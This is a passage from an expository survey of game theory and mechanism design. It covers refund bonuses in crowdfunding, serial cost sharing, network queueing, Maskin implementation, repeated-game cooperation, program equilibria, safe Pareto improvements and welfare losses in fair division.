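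Amnon Rapoport and Dalit Eshed-Levy disputed the conclusion that free riding was the main problem. In 1989 they showed that fear of loss can also cause inefficiency, although they too found the best results when contributions were compulsory, according to Cartwright and Stepanova's *Efficiency in a forced contribution threshold public good game* (2017).

Cartwright and Stepanova then examined when forced contributions work. In one of their examples, five people have 6 each. If at least three volunteer, all five pay their 6 and each gets a good worth 13. If fewer volunteer, the volunteers lose their 6 and the others keep theirs. Nobody volunteering is an equilibrium, and volunteering makes sense only if each of the others volunteers with a probability above 43%. In their experiment, which varied the number of players and the value of the good, forced contributions did not always produce high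 efficiency.

The evidence on refunds is mixed. In *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) asked 3,000 households to donate to a university and found that offering refunds increased donations, as Bagnoli and Lipman's theory predicts. In laboratory experiments by Cartwright and Stepanova (2015), refunds raised efficiency only when people had little money relative to the amount the group needed.

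Jacobson and Spraggon (2025), in *No Refund, No Problem*, found that automatic refunds increased contributions only weakly. Risk-averse people contributed less overall, but when a refund was possible, more risk-tolerant people reduced their contributions relative to those of risk-averse people. This matters for the 1999 proposal, which relies on risk-averse agents, because a refund may encourage risk-averse people to contribute while making risk-tolerant people more willing to gamble that others will pay.

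### Bonuses in a crowdfunding experiment

Refund bonuses have done better. *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) tested them with groups of ten people, who had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Each participant privately learned what the project was worth to them, between 20 and 100. They could contribute several times and saw all contributions as they came in. Two projects with different bonus rules ran at the same time. Every project was worth funding, because its total value to the group was at least 469.

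If a project failed, contributors got their money back. Some projects also paid a bonus of 20%, either of everything a person had contributed or only of what they had contributed in the first minute.

| | No bonus | Bonus at any time | Bonus in first minute only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 43.5% | 60.5% | 67.0% |
| Average shortfall of failed projects | 86 | 29 | 50 |
| Average bonus payments per project | 0 | 21.4 | 12.8 |
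| Average return to a fundraiser whose costs are 273 | 15.4 | 3.1 | 16.4 |

Both bonuses raised the funding rate significantly and did not differ significantly from each other, but the early bonus was cheaper. When all contributions earned a bonus, people tended to wait, and many projects did not get close enough for one person to complete the funding until the last ten seconds. With the early bonus, projects typically got that close about halfway through. A fundraiser with a markup of roughly 10% over costs would have earned slightly more with the early bonus than with none, even after paying for the failures.

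The bonus also gave participants a substantial guarantee. Someone with a valuation of 60 who contributed 50 in the first minute would gain 10 whether or not the project succeeded. If everyone had played safe in this way, every project would have received enough money, but the participants would have gained only about 100 per project in total, because they lost any contributions above 300. They actually gained about 140 without a bonus and about 215 with the early bonus. The security levels are a poor guide to the participants' payoffs here, because most of the bonus's value came from better coordination.

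Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes a newer experiment by the same three researchers, in which a buyer needs several, but not all, of the owners to sell. Owners who hold out can earn more than those who sell, just as the fourth person gained by not pledging. In the second half of the sessions, the bonus increased the number of sales by 35%, and the buyer reached the required number nearly twice as often.

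An organizer might also offer bonuses to show confidence in a project, since the promise costs more if the project is likely to fail. *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2025) shows that bonuses can signal a project's quality to investors who cannot judge it themselves.

### Sharing costs so that small users are safe

Members of a group may also share a facility but use it to different extents. They then need a way to divide the cost, and a user may need protection against heavy use by others. In 1992, the economist Hervé Moulin and the computer scientist Scott Shenker proposed a rule for this called *serial cost sharing*.

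Suppose that supplying q units costs q², and two users ask for 1 and 3 units. The total cost is 4² = 16. Average-cost sharing charges both users the same price per unit, so they pay 4 and 12. Serial cost sharing works in steps:

1. It calculates what the cost would be if both users asked for 1 unit, which is 2² = 4, and charges each of them half.
2. The larger user pays the remaining 12.

The smaller user pays 2 and the larger user 14. If the larger user asks for 9 units instead of 3, the smaller user still pays 2, but would pay 10 under average-cost sharing. With more users, each step raises everyone who wants more to the next-highest demand and divides the added cost equally among them.

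When each extra unit costs more than the last, a user who asks for q units pays at most C(nq)/n, where n is the number of users and C is the cost function. This is an equal share of the total cost if everyone asked for q units. Suppose there are two users, four units cost 16 in total, and each unit is worth 8 to one of the users. That user can ask for 2 units and be sure of a payoff of at least 16 − 8 = 8. Under average-cost sharing, the other user could make any amount too expensive, so the security level is 0.

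The rule also prevents overuse when the users are alike. If both value a unit at 8, each asks for 2 units under serial cost sharing, and their payoffs total 16, the highest possible. Under average-cost sharing, each asks for 2.67 units because the other user bears part of the extra cost, and the total payoff is 14.2. With ten such users, the total drops to 5.3 under average-cost sharing but stays at 16 under the serial rule.

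Moulin and Shenker proved that their rule has only one Nash equilibrium when preferences are convex and each extra unit costs more than the last. At that equilibrium, no group of users can all gain by changing their demands together. The equilibrium may still be Pareto dominated if users can pay each other. Suppose each unit is worth 4 to the first user and 8 to the second. They ask for 1 and 3 units and get payoffs of 2 and 10. If the second user paid the first user 3 to ask for nothing and took 4 units, their payoffs would be 3 and 13.

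The protection causes this loss because the first user's unit raises the total cost from 9 to 16, but that user pays only 2 for it. Average-cost sharing produces the highest total payoff here because the price drives the first user out and the second takes 4 units, which leaves them with payoffs of 0 and 16. A designer who wants the highest total would prefer average-cost sharing, but one who cares about the worse-off user would choose the serial rule.

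### Queues in a network

*Making Greed Work in Networks* (Shenker, 1995) applies the same idea to a switch that forwards data packets for several senders. Each sender chooses how much to send and dislikes having packets waiting in the queue. In the model, packets arrive at random, and if total traffic is a share r of capacity, the switch holds r/(1 − r) packets on average. The order in which the switch handles them determines whose packets wait.

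Suppose one sender uses 20% of a switch's capacity and another uses 70%. The switch then holds 0.9/0.1 = 9 packets on average. If it serves them in order of arrival, 2 of the 9 belong to the lighter sender. If the heavier sender increases its traffic to 79%, the lighter sender's average rises from 2 packets to 20, although it sends no more than before.

*Fair Share*, the serial rule for queues, gives priority to each sender's traffic up to the amount the lightest sender sends. If the lighter of two senders uses 20% of the switch's capacity, the first 20% from each sender goes ahead of the rest of the heavier sender's traffic. The lighter sender then has an average of 0.33 packets in the switch, however much the other sends.

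Shenker proved that Fair Share always protects senders in this way. He also proved that it has a unique equilibrium, which senders can reach quickly by simple trial and error. Serving packets in order of arrival guarantees none of this. But no way of ordering the packets can guarantee a Pareto optimal equilibrium for all preferences the senders might have. Fair Share's equilibrium is Pareto optimal when all senders have the same preferences, because each then bears its proper share of the congestion it causes.

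### Rules that make every equilibrium Pareto optimal

Shenker's negative result applies to a switch, which can only decide whose packets wait. A designer with more freedom could write a game from scratch. In 1978, Leonid Hurwicz and David Schmeidler asked whether a single set of rules could guarantee that an equilibrium in fixed actions exists, and that every such equilibrium is Pareto optimal, whatever the agents' preferences. They assumed that agents rank the outcomes without ties.

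With two agents, the only such rules make one of them a dictator. The argument is easy to follow when there are just two possible outcomes, x and y:

1. Suppose agent A prefers x and agent B prefers y. If the equilibrium outcome is x, B must be unable to change it, so A has an action that forces x. If the outcome is y, B has an action that forces y.
2. Suppose their preferences are the other way round. By the same reasoning, either A can force y or B can force x.
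3. If both agents can force x, they may both do so even when both prefer y. Neither can then change the outcome alone, so this is an equilibrium, but it is not Pareto optimal. The same problem arises if both can force y.
4. The only remaining possibility is that one agent can force either outcome, which makes it a dictator.

A simple alternative works for three agents. Agent A names either B or C as king, and the king chooses the outcome. In equilibrium, the king gets its favorite outcome, so no other outcome can be better for everyone. A names the agent whose favorite outcome A prefers. No agent is a dictator, because B and C depend on A's choice and A can only choose between their favorites.

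Majority voting does not work as well. If all three agents vote for x, no single vote can change the result, so this is an equilibrium even when all three prefer y.

Eric Maskin asked a more general question in 1977: for which goals can a designer write a game whose equilibrium outcomes are exactly the desired ones? A goal here specifies which outcomes are acceptable for each combination of preferences. Maskin found two conditions:

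- *Monotonicity.* If an outcome is acceptable and preferences change without lowering it relative to any other outcome in anyone's ranking, it must remain acceptable.
- *No veto power.* If all agents but one rank an outcome highest, it must be acceptable.

Every achievable goal is monotonic. Suppose an equilibrium leads to an acceptable outcome. If preferences change but that outcome does not drop in anyone's ranking, no agent gains a reason to deviate, so it is still an equilibrium outcome. With at least three agents, every goal that satisfies monotonicity and no veto power is achievable.

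Pareto optimality meets both conditions if agents rank outcomes without ties. With three or more agents, a designer can therefore write a game whose equilibrium outcomes are exactly the Pareto optimal ones. Wolpert and Tumer claimed the same match for fully guaranteed payoffs, but in this game the agents still affect each other.

Choosing the highest sum of payoffs fails the first condition. Suppose outcome x is worth 4 to A and nothing to B and C, while y is worth 1 to each of B and C and nothing to A. Then x has the higher total, 4 against 2. If x were worth only 1 to A, y would have the higher total, but each agent would still rank the outcomes the same way. A game that depends only on the agents' rankings would have the same equilibria in both cases, so it could not always select the outcome with the higher total.

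Maskin's general construction is also unlikely to suit large systems of simple agents. Each agent reports everyone's preferences, proposes an outcome and names a whole number. If the reports conflict in certain ways, the agent with the highest number chooses the outcome. Bagnoli and Lipman call such devices "seemingly artificial" and offer their refund game as a more natural alternative. The agents also need to know each other's preferences. Without that knowledge, efficient rules may require a subsidy, as in Myerson and Satterthwaite's model of trade.

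### Adding a guaranteed minimum

The rules that make every equilibrium Pareto optimal can leave agents with very bad outcomes. In the game with a king, the king may choose the outcome that is worst for the other two. A designer who also wants to protect agents could let each of them insist on the status quo, but this conflicts with the no veto power condition. If two of three agents rank a project first and the third would lose from it, the condition requires the project to be acceptable, while the guarantee rules it out.

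A right to opt out and keep one's starting position also creates a bad Nash equilibrium when nobody can gain by acting alone. In that equilibrium everyone opts out, just as nobody pledges in the bad equilibrium under refunds and nobody trades in the one in Riane's model.

The failure bonus avoids this because it pays an agent who takes part when no one else does. However, it needs an organizer who is committed to paying, and the organizer could also stay out. Tabarrok mentions an equilibrium in which the organizer offers no contract because too many people would reject it. He excludes it because people would in fact want to accept the contract once it was offered. Bagnoli and Lipman's assumptions likewise exclude the bad equilibria of the refund game without changing its rules.

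The designer could more easily combine efficiency with a weaker guarantee, which requires only that no agent is worse off in equilibrium than at the start and doesn't let anyone opt out. The no veto power condition is then often harmless when agents trade private goods, because each agent would most like to own everything, so no outcome is best for all but one of three or more agents. With public goods, Anderlini and Siconolfi (1999), in *Efficient Provision of Public Goods with Endogenous Redistribution*, construct a mechanism that can reach every Pareto optimal allocation that leaves nobody worse off than at the start. The government selects the allocation by setting weights related to its Lindahl prices, and payments between agents sum to zero.

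Such a guarantee protects an agent only if the others also play their equilibrium strategies. If one of them makes a mistake or behaves maliciously, the agent may end up worse off than it started. The guarantees in the 1999 proposal were meant to remove this risk.

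## Guarantees in repeated games and between agents that can commit

Agents that meet repeatedly can reward and punish each other without a designer changing the rules. Agents that can bind themselves to conditional promises can do this even in a single game. In both cases, the payoff an agent can guarantee itself limits how severely the others can punish it.

### The folk theorem

In a repeated game, the same agents play the same game round after round. Suppose each agent values a payoff in the next round at a fraction δ of the same payoff now. This *discount factor* lies between 0 and 1, and may reflect impatience or the chance that there will be another round.

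The *folk theorem* applies to any average payoffs that some mixture of outcomes can produce and that give every agent more than its punishment level, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it. If the agents are patient enough, meaning that δ is close enough to 1, some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game has these payoffs. The agents follow a plan that produces them, and if one agent departs from the plan, the others hold it to its punishment level from then on. With two agents, the punishment level equals the security level, but with three or more it may be higher.

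In the helping game, each agent can hold the other to 0 by never helping. Patient agents may help each other in every round, for a total of 4 per round. The second agent may also help in every round while the first helps slightly more than a third of the time, so that the first averages almost 2.67 and the second slightly more than 0. It is also an equilibrium for both to help in one round out of a hundred, or never. As in a single game, no equilibrium gives an agent less than its security level. The guaranteed levels therefore limit how low equilibrium payoffs can be, but they don't determine which equilibrium the agents reach.

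### How a higher guarantee can undermine cooperation

Suppose both agents help until one of them fails to, after which neither ever helps again. As long as they cooperate, each gets b − c per round. An agent that stops helping gets b once and nothing afterwards. It has no reason to stop if

(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, that is, if δ ≥ c/b.

With c = 1 and b = 3, the discount factor must be at least 1/3. A harsher punishment could not lower this threshold, because an agent can always secure 0 by not helping.

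Now suppose somebody guarantees each agent a payoff of f per round once cooperation has broken down. The condition becomes

(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b + δf/(1 − δ), that is, δ ≥ c/(b − f).

At f = 1 the threshold rises to 1/2. At f = 2 it is 1, which no agent that discounts the future can reach.

A guarantee of 1 therefore harms two agents with a discount factor of 0.4 if they would otherwise have kept helping each other and got 2 each. With the guarantee, each would rather stop, and they end up with 1 each. If the world utility includes an outsider who pays for the guarantee, it falls from 4 to 0. Agents that would never have helped each other now get 1 instead of 0, so the guarantee's effect on the agents depends on which equilibrium they would have reached without it.

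A payment that agents receive in every round, whether or not they cooperate, does not weaken cooperation in this way, because it adds the same amount to both sides of the condition and leaves the threshold at 1/3. A guarantee weakens cooperation only if it is worth more to an agent after cooperation breaks down than before.

### Public insurance and private help

Economists have studied this effect in insurance. Households with fluctuating incomes can insure each other if those that had a good year support those that had a bad one. Where no court enforces such an arrangement, a household may help the others only because they would otherwise exclude it from future help, and public insurance makes that exclusion less harmful.

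Attanasio and Ríos-Rull (2000), in *Consumption smoothing in island economies*, show that compulsory public insurance can make people better or worse off when they cannot commit to their private arrangements. In their model, the public insurance covers shocks that affect everyone, while private arrangements cover individual bad luck. Krueger and Perri (2010) point out in *Public versus Private Risk Sharing* that the model has many agents, but they can only insure each other in pairs.

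Krueger and Perri study a tax whose revenue the government pays back in equal shares. A simple version of their model has two households and no savings. Each year, one household, chosen at random, has the higher income. A household that refuses to share its income can never share with the other again, but it still pays the tax and receives half of the revenue. The table shows the best arrangement the households can sustain if their incomes before tax are 1.25 and 0.75, their discount factor is 0.9 and their utility is the logarithm of consumption.

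| Tax rate | Incomes after tax | Consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25 and 0.75 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| 40% | 1.15 and 0.85 | 1.05 and 0.95 |
| 60% | 1.10 and 0.90 | 1.10 and 0.90 |

Without the tax, the households insure each other fully. A tax of 40% makes their incomes safer but their consumption riskier, because the household with the higher income fears exclusion less and so gives less. At 60%, private sharing has stopped. A higher tax reduces the risk to consumption only beyond that point.

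The effect is less clear-cut in a large population. Krueger and Perri simulated one with income risks estimated from American household data for 2000 to 2007. Raising the tax rate from 0 to 40% always reduced private insurance. Total insurance fell when the discount factor was 0.95, hardly changed at 0.9 and rose at 0.8. They also simulated an economy in which households can only save and borrow, and always repay their debts. In that economy, taxes never reduced private insurance by more than they added in public insurance. Both simulations compare long-run outcomes and leave out the effect of taxes on work.

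The evidence comes from PROGRESA, a Mexican welfare program. Attanasio and Ríos-Rull found that government programs displaced some private transfers between households. But Albarran and Attanasio (2003), in *Empirical implications of limited commitment*, note that this could also happen if households shared risks perfectly or gave out of altruism. Of these explanations, only the theory of weak enforcement predicts that the size of the displacement depends on how much incomes vary.

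The program started later in 186 randomly chosen localities of the 506 in its evaluation, which made a test possible. *Limited commitment and crowding out of private transfers* reports that public transfers displaced more private ones in villages where incomes varied less, as the theory predicts. Households in such villages have less to lose from exclusion even without the program. The result supports the mechanism, but it does not show that the program left anyone worse off.

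### Programs that read each other

Cooperation in a repeated game requires patience, but agents that can make binding conditional commitments can cooperate without it. In 2004, Tennenholtz introduced *program equilibrium*, in which each agent submits a computer program that can read the other's program before it chooses an action. In the helping game, an agent could submit a program that helps if the other program is identical to it and otherwise does not help. If both agents submit this program, each gets 2. If only one does, the other receives no help and gets at most 0, so submitting it is an equilibrium for both agents even though they play only once.

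In 2010, Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai and two colleagues proved a folk theorem for more general commitment devices. With two agents, any feasible payoffs that give each at least its security level are possible in equilibrium. These include both good and bad outcomes, as with patient agents in a repeated game. For example, two programs that never help are in equilibrium.

Bastianello and Ismail (2022), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, use a simpler kind of commitment. A *conditional strategy* specifies an agent's action for every combination of actions by the others, as in "I will help if you help, and not otherwise". The agents submit their strategies at the same time. If only one outcome fits all the strategies, that outcome results. If several fit, Bastianello and Ismail select the one that is best for everyone. For example, if both agents in the helping game submit the strategy just quoted,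 the strategies allow both to help or neither to help, and both help because that is better for each of them. If no outcome fits, or several fit and none is best for everyone, the agents disagree, and each gets the worst payoff in the game.

Their results depend on the number of agents:

- With two agents, an outcome in fixed actions can occur in equilibrium exactly when it gives each agent at least what it can guarantee itself without randomizing. Each agent promises to do its part if the other does, and otherwise to take the action that is worst for the other.
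- With three agents, at least one equilibrium is Pareto optimal. The proof starts from a Pareto optimal outcome that gives one of the agents its highest possible payoff, so that agent has no reason to deviate. The strategies ensure that if either of the others deviates, no outcome fits and everyone gets the worst payoff.
- With four or more agents, every outcome of the game can occur in equilibrium, because the agents can choose strategies under which any deviation leads to disagreement.

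The last result implies that an equilibrium can give an agent less than its security level in the original game. The agent's maximin strategy protects it against anything the others do, but not against a disagreement that imposes the worst payoff on everyone. A designer who lets many agents make conditional commitments should ensure that failing to agree leaves them no worse off than playing without commitments.

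### Safe Pareto improvements

The ability to commit does not determine which of the many equilibria agents should choose. Consider a game of chicken in which both drivers get 3 if both swerve and −9 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. Each driver can guarantee itself 1 by swerving. But if each expects the other to swerve, both expect to get 5. No agreement can give them both that much, since their payoffs never add up to more than 6, and they may well both drive straight and crash.

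A *safe Pareto improvement* replaces a game with another one that leaves nobody worse off, however the agents would have played the original, so they don't need to agree on what would have happened. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, introduced the concept with an example of two countries that both want a desert with oil. Each sends a representative, who can choose whether to demand the desert, with or without an army. Having an army is better for a country whatever the other does. If both countries send an army and demand the desert, they go to war.

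The countries can instruct their representatives not to use armies and to treat a clash of demands as if it were a war, without telling them what to demand. The instructions bind a representative only if the other country gives the same ones. The representatives then face the same strategic problem as before and presumably make the same demands, but if both demand the desert, the result is a harmless dispute.

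The argument rests on two assumptions:

1. Agents never choose a strictly dominated action, one that is worse than some other action whatever the others do, and removing such actions does not change how they play.
2. Agents play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of each agent's payoffs. Changing the scale means multiplying an agent's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant.

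Changing the scale in this way doesn't change best responses, equilibria or maximin strategies. But people may still react to the size of the stakes, and be more willing to risk a crash when they would lose less from it.

The countries must also be able to check that the representatives follow the altered payoffs, which is difficult when the representatives decide in their heads. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) proposes commitments that others can check by watching what the agents do. The agents first play a *token game*, in which each announces an action that has no effect in itself. They have committed in advance to carry out a particular plan for each pair of announcements.

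### Chicken with tokens

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, apply this to the game of chicken above and let the agents pay each other. They give the second driver an extra action, conceding, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never choose it, since swerving is always better. But conceding produces a total of 8, more than any other outcome, so there is a surplus the agents can share through payments.

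| Actions or tokens | Original payoffs | Payoffs with tokens |
|---|---|---|
| both dare | (−9, −9) | (−2, −2) |
| first dares, second swerves | (5, 1) | (5, 3) |
| first swerves, second dares | (1, 5) | (3, 5) |
| both swerve | (3, 3) | (4, 4) |

Each payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, so under the second assumption the agents play the token game as they would have played the original. If the first driver announces "dare" and the second "swerve", the second swerves and the first pays it 3. If both announce "dare", a random draw makes them crash with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise. They have to keep some risk of a crash, because without it daring would be more attractive than in the original game.

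No outcome is worse for either driver, and each of the four is better for at least one of them. The payoff that a driver can guarantee itself by swerving rises from 1 to 3, so the floor for the sum of payoffs rises from 2 to 6. Hargreaves Heap and Seven's adjustments also raised guarantees without changing incentives, but somebody outside the game had to add or remove payoffs. Here nobody outside has to do this, because the higher guarantee comes out of a total payoff that the drivers could not reach before.

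Without the option of conceding, payments between the drivers don't help, since every outcome except a crash already has the highest possible total. Sauerberg and Oesterheld then add an outside bettor. The drivers commit never to crash, but if both announce "dare", they pay the bettor 24 in total, which leaves each with the same −9 as in a crash. Otherwise, the bettor gets nothing. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver dares with probability 1/6, so the bettor should be willing to pay up to 24/36, or about 0.67, for this contract. The drivers split the price, so each is better off by about 0.33 whatever happens.

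The bettor must not be able to influence the drivers, and the price must stay secret until they have played, so that it does not affect what they expect of each other. The bettor takes a risk, so the contract is a safe improvement only for the drivers.

Weak triviality covers only comparisons in which no agent is worse off, and a safe Pareto improvement guarantees that no agent will be. In a weakly trivial system, such an improvement can therefore never lower world utility, and the designer does not need to predict which equilibrium the agents will reach. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) suggests using this approach to compare sets of rules that each have several equilibria, and extends it to measures other than Pareto improvement. A designer could therefore look for changes that are sure to raise world utility even if some agents lose.

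But a game may have no safe improvement, or it may have several that favor different agents. In tests on randomly generated two-agent games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made token games much more likely to offer an improvement. Payments also tended to make choosing between improvements harder, because the agents then have to bargain over how to divide the gain.

### Programs that renegotiate

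DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, offer a partial solution to this bargaining problem. Their agents submit programs that can read each other, and each agent chooses its program to maximize its expected payoff given what it believes about the others. These beliefs may be wrong, so the programs need not be in Nash equilibrium. Each program has a default way of playing and works in three steps:

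1. It calculates what would happen if all the programs played their defaults.
2. Each program names a set of outcomes that it would accept instead, all at least as good for everyone as the default outcome. The set may depend on the other programs.
3. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule selects an outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, the programs play their defaults.

An agent might refuse to renegotiate for fear of weakening its bargaining position. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that it can safely accept certain outcomes. The original game of chicken, without the option of conceding, is an example. Its Pareto optimal outcomes range from (5, 1) to (1, 5), so the lowest payoff a driver gets in any of them is 1. Suppose both drivers dare by default, which would lead to a crash. The first driver can offer to accept any outcome that gives the second exactly 1 and itself at least 1. This concedes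 nothing, because the second would get 1 even in the first driver's favorite outcome. If the first driver also offered to accept (3, 3), the second might hold out for it.

If the second driver makes the corresponding offer, the two sets overlap at (1, 1). The drivers can produce these payoffs with a random draw in which they crash with probability 1/6 and both swerve otherwise. Even a driver whose default is to dare then gets at least 1, the payoff each driver could have secured by swerving. The guarantee therefore doesn't require cautious agents, whereas the 1999 proposal did.

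In general, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that agents have no reason to avoid programs that guarantee each of them at least its lowest payoff in any Pareto optimal outcome. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- All agents take part, know each other's payoffs and can read each other's programs exactly.
- The agents can adjust outcomes finely, for example by randomizing together.
- Each agent is certain that the others will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate. If it adds the safe offers to its set, the others will at most add some of the same outcomes to theirs.
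- If the overlap grows by outcomes that are at least as good for everyone as the one the rule selected, the new selection is no worse for anyone.
- An agent that expects the same payoff either way prefers to accept more outcomes.

The assumption about punishment is the most doubtful, because it concerns what agents believe about programs that strangers wrote. DiGiovanni and colleagues ask which plausible conditions would violate it.

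The guarantee can be higher than the security level. In one of their examples, two assistants each propose one of three times for a meeting. The payoffs are (3, 1) if they agree on the first time, (1, 3) for the second and (1, 1) for the third, and both get 0 if they disagree. An assistant can secure only 3/7 on its own, by randomizing, but renegotiation guarantees it 1. In the helping game, however, the guarantee is lower than the security level. An agent that helps without receiving help gets −1, and this outcome is Pareto optimal, so the guarantee is only −1, while an agent can secure 0 by not helping.

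The guarantee also cannot be any higher under these assumptions. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that when the agents cannot all get their favorite outcomes, they may end up with barely more than the guaranteed payoffs, even if they renegotiate many times and improve the outcome in every round. This happens if each agent believes that the other will probably give up almost everything in the last round, so both make only tiny concessions until then. In the game of chicken, the drivers' payoffs could add up to barely more than 2, although 6 was possible.

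## Pareto optimal outcomes with poor world utility

Trading, refund bonuses and renegotiation can all bring agents to a Pareto optimal outcome. In a weakly trivial system with finitely many outcomes, one of the Pareto optimal outcomes has the highest world utility, but the others may have much lower world utility. Moving between two Pareto optimal outcomes with different payoffs always makes some agent worse off, so weak triviality does not determine which has the higher world utility. For this reason, Wolpert and Tumer warn that a Pareto optimal outcome may be poor for the system.

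Suppose agents A and B share two indivisible goods. A values the first good at 0.98 and the second at 0.02, while B values them at 0.51 and 0.49.

| First good goes to | Second good goes to | A's payoff | B's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | B | 0.98 | 0.49 | 1.47 |
| B | A | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| B | B | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All four allocations are Pareto optimal. If B has the first good and A the second, a swap would raise A's utility by 0.96 and lower B's by only 0.02, but B has no reason to agree. Two agents that start with this allocation and refuse any loss will stay at a total utility of 0.53. Requiring a fair share would not solve this either, because no allocation gives both agents at least half of what the two goods are worth to them, and the one with the highest total leaves B 0.01 short.

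The poor allocation is Pareto optimal only because the agents can neither pay each other nor draw lots. With money, A could pay B 0.1 for the swap, and both would gain. Or they could agree on a lottery in which they swap with probability 90% and B gets both goods otherwise. A's expected utility would be 0.88 and B's would be 0.54.

### How large the loss can be

In *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods*, Bei, Lu and colleagues (2019) calculated the largest possible loss in total value from a Pareto optimal allocation among n agents. They assume that a bundle is worth the sum of its goods, and they scale each agent's values so that all the goods together are worth 1 to it. With two agents, the best total can then be up to 3 times that of a Pareto optimal allocation, and this factor grows in proportion to n².

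The upper limit holds because the total is at least 1/n in any Pareto optimal allocation and at most n in the best one, since no agent can get more than 1. The total is at least 1/n because at least one agent must have 1/n or more. If every agent had less, each would prefer some other agent's bundle, since at least one of the n bundles must be worth 1/n or more to it. Following these preferences from agent to agent eventually leads to a cycle, and every agent in the cycle would gain by taking the bundle it prefers, so the allocation would not be Pareto optimal.

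An example with n goods comes close to this limit. The first agent values every good at about 1/n, with a slight preference for good 1. Each later agent i values good i − 1 at almost 1 and good i at almost 0.

- If each agent i gets good i, the total is only about 1/n. This is Pareto optimal. Everyone needs at least one good to avoid a loss, so everyone must end up with exactly one. The first agent would insist on good 1, which leaves agent 2 with good 2, and so on down the line.
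- If each later agent gets the good it wants and the first agent takes the last one, the total is about n − 1 + 1/n.

The second total is n² − n + 1 times the first, which is 3 for two agents and 91 for ten.

Lotteries reduce the maximum loss from order n² to order n. If the agents' expected payoffs add up to less than 1, a lottery for the whole set of goods can give each agent a chance of winning that is higher than its current payoff. The original allocation is therefore not Pareto optimal, so the total payoff of a Pareto optimum is at least 1. The total can be exactly 1, since giving everything to one agent is Pareto optimal if that agent values every good.

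All these limits depend on how the agents' utilities are scaled. If a single good is worth 1 to A and 1,000 to B, leaving it with A is Pareto optimal, but the total utility is a thousandth of what it would be if B had the good.

### Groups that make most members unhappy

In *Price of Pareto Optimality in Hedonic Games*, Elkind, Fanelli and Flammini define a counterpart to the price of anarchy that uses the worst Pareto optimal outcome instead of the worst equilibrium. In a *hedonic game*, agents divide into groups, and each cares only about who is in its own group. In the simplest version, an agent assigns a positive or negative value to every other agent, and its payoff is the sum of its values for the other members of its group.

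Bullinger, Chatziafratis and Shahkar (2025) point out in *Welfare Approximation in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* that a Pareto optimal outcome in these games may even have a negative total. Suppose a host and two guests form a group. The host and each guest value each other at 1, but the guests value each other at −3. The host gets 2 and each guest gets −2, for a total of −2. This is Pareto optimal because the host would get less in any other group. If one guest left, the total would be 2.

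A guaranteed minimum payoff would help here. If guests are free to leave, each can secure a payoff of 0, so neither has to accept −2 and the total cannot be negative.

Finding a Pareto optimal grouping is also much easier than finding one with a high total. Efficient methods can find a Pareto optimal grouping when the two agents in every pair value each other equally. But Bullinger and colleagues prove that, even if every value is 1, 0 or one fixed negative number, it is NP-hard to come within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the best total for any ε above 0. When ε is small, that factor is only slightly smaller than n.

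Their proof uses the problem of finding the largest set of nodes in a network that are all linked to each other. Each node becomes an agent, and agents without a link dislike each other. An extra agent likes all the others and is liked by them, so the best grouping puts it together with the largest fully linked set. The grouping problem is easier if the values over all pairs add up to at least 0. A randomized algorithm then gets within a factor of order log n of the best total on average.

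### What a fairness requirement costs

A designer could exclude the worst Pareto optima by requiring a minimum payoff for every agent. If each of n agents must get at least 1/n of its value for all the goods, the total is at least 1, by the same reasoning as the earlier floor for world utility. Pareto optimality alone ensures a total of only 1/n. But the requirement may rule out the best allocation.

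Suppose A values three goods at 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and B values them at 0.50, 0.01 and 0.49. Giving A the first two goods and B the third produces the highest possible total, 1.48, but B gets only 0.49. Both agents get at least half only if one takes the first good and the other takes the other two, for a total of 1. Raising B's payoff by 0.01 therefore lowers the total by 0.48.

Bei and colleagues cite a 2012 result by Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues on how much this requirement can lower the total. The best possible total can be up to n − 1 + 1/n times the best total among allocations that meet the requirement. This factor is 1.5 for two agents and 9.1 for ten. The result excludes cases where no allocation meets the requirement, such as the two-good example. Bei and colleagues instead studied requirements that some allocation always meets. The table shows the factor by which the total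 may fall short of the best possible under these requirements.

| Requirement | Best qualifying allocation, two agents | Best qualifying allocation, n agents | Worst qualifying allocation, n agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No envy after removing one good | between 1.14 and 1.16 | order √n | no limit |
| Highest product of payoffs | between 1.17 and 1.25 | order n | order n |
| Highest minimum payoff | 1.5 | order n | no limit for n ≥ 3 |
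| Highest minimum, then highest second-lowest payoff, and so on | 1.5 | order n | order n |
| Pareto optimality | 1 | 1 | order n² |

Under the first requirement, an agent may prefer another's bundle to its own only if removing some single good from that bundle would end the preference. Little welfare is lost if the designer picks the best allocation that meets this requirement. Siddharth Barman and two colleagues proved in 2020 that the loss is at most a factor of order √n. But the requirement alone doesn't guarantee any welfare. Suppose each agent wants a different good, and each receives one good that only another agent wants. All payoffs are 0, but the allocation still meets the requirement because removing the only good in a bundle leaves nothing to envy.

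Maximizing the minimum payoff has a similar weakness. Suppose two of three agents want only the first good and the third wants only the second. One agent must go without, which makes the minimum 0 in every allocation, so even an allocation that gives nobody anything useful counts as optimal. Considering the second-lowest payoff as well, and then the next, solves this problem.

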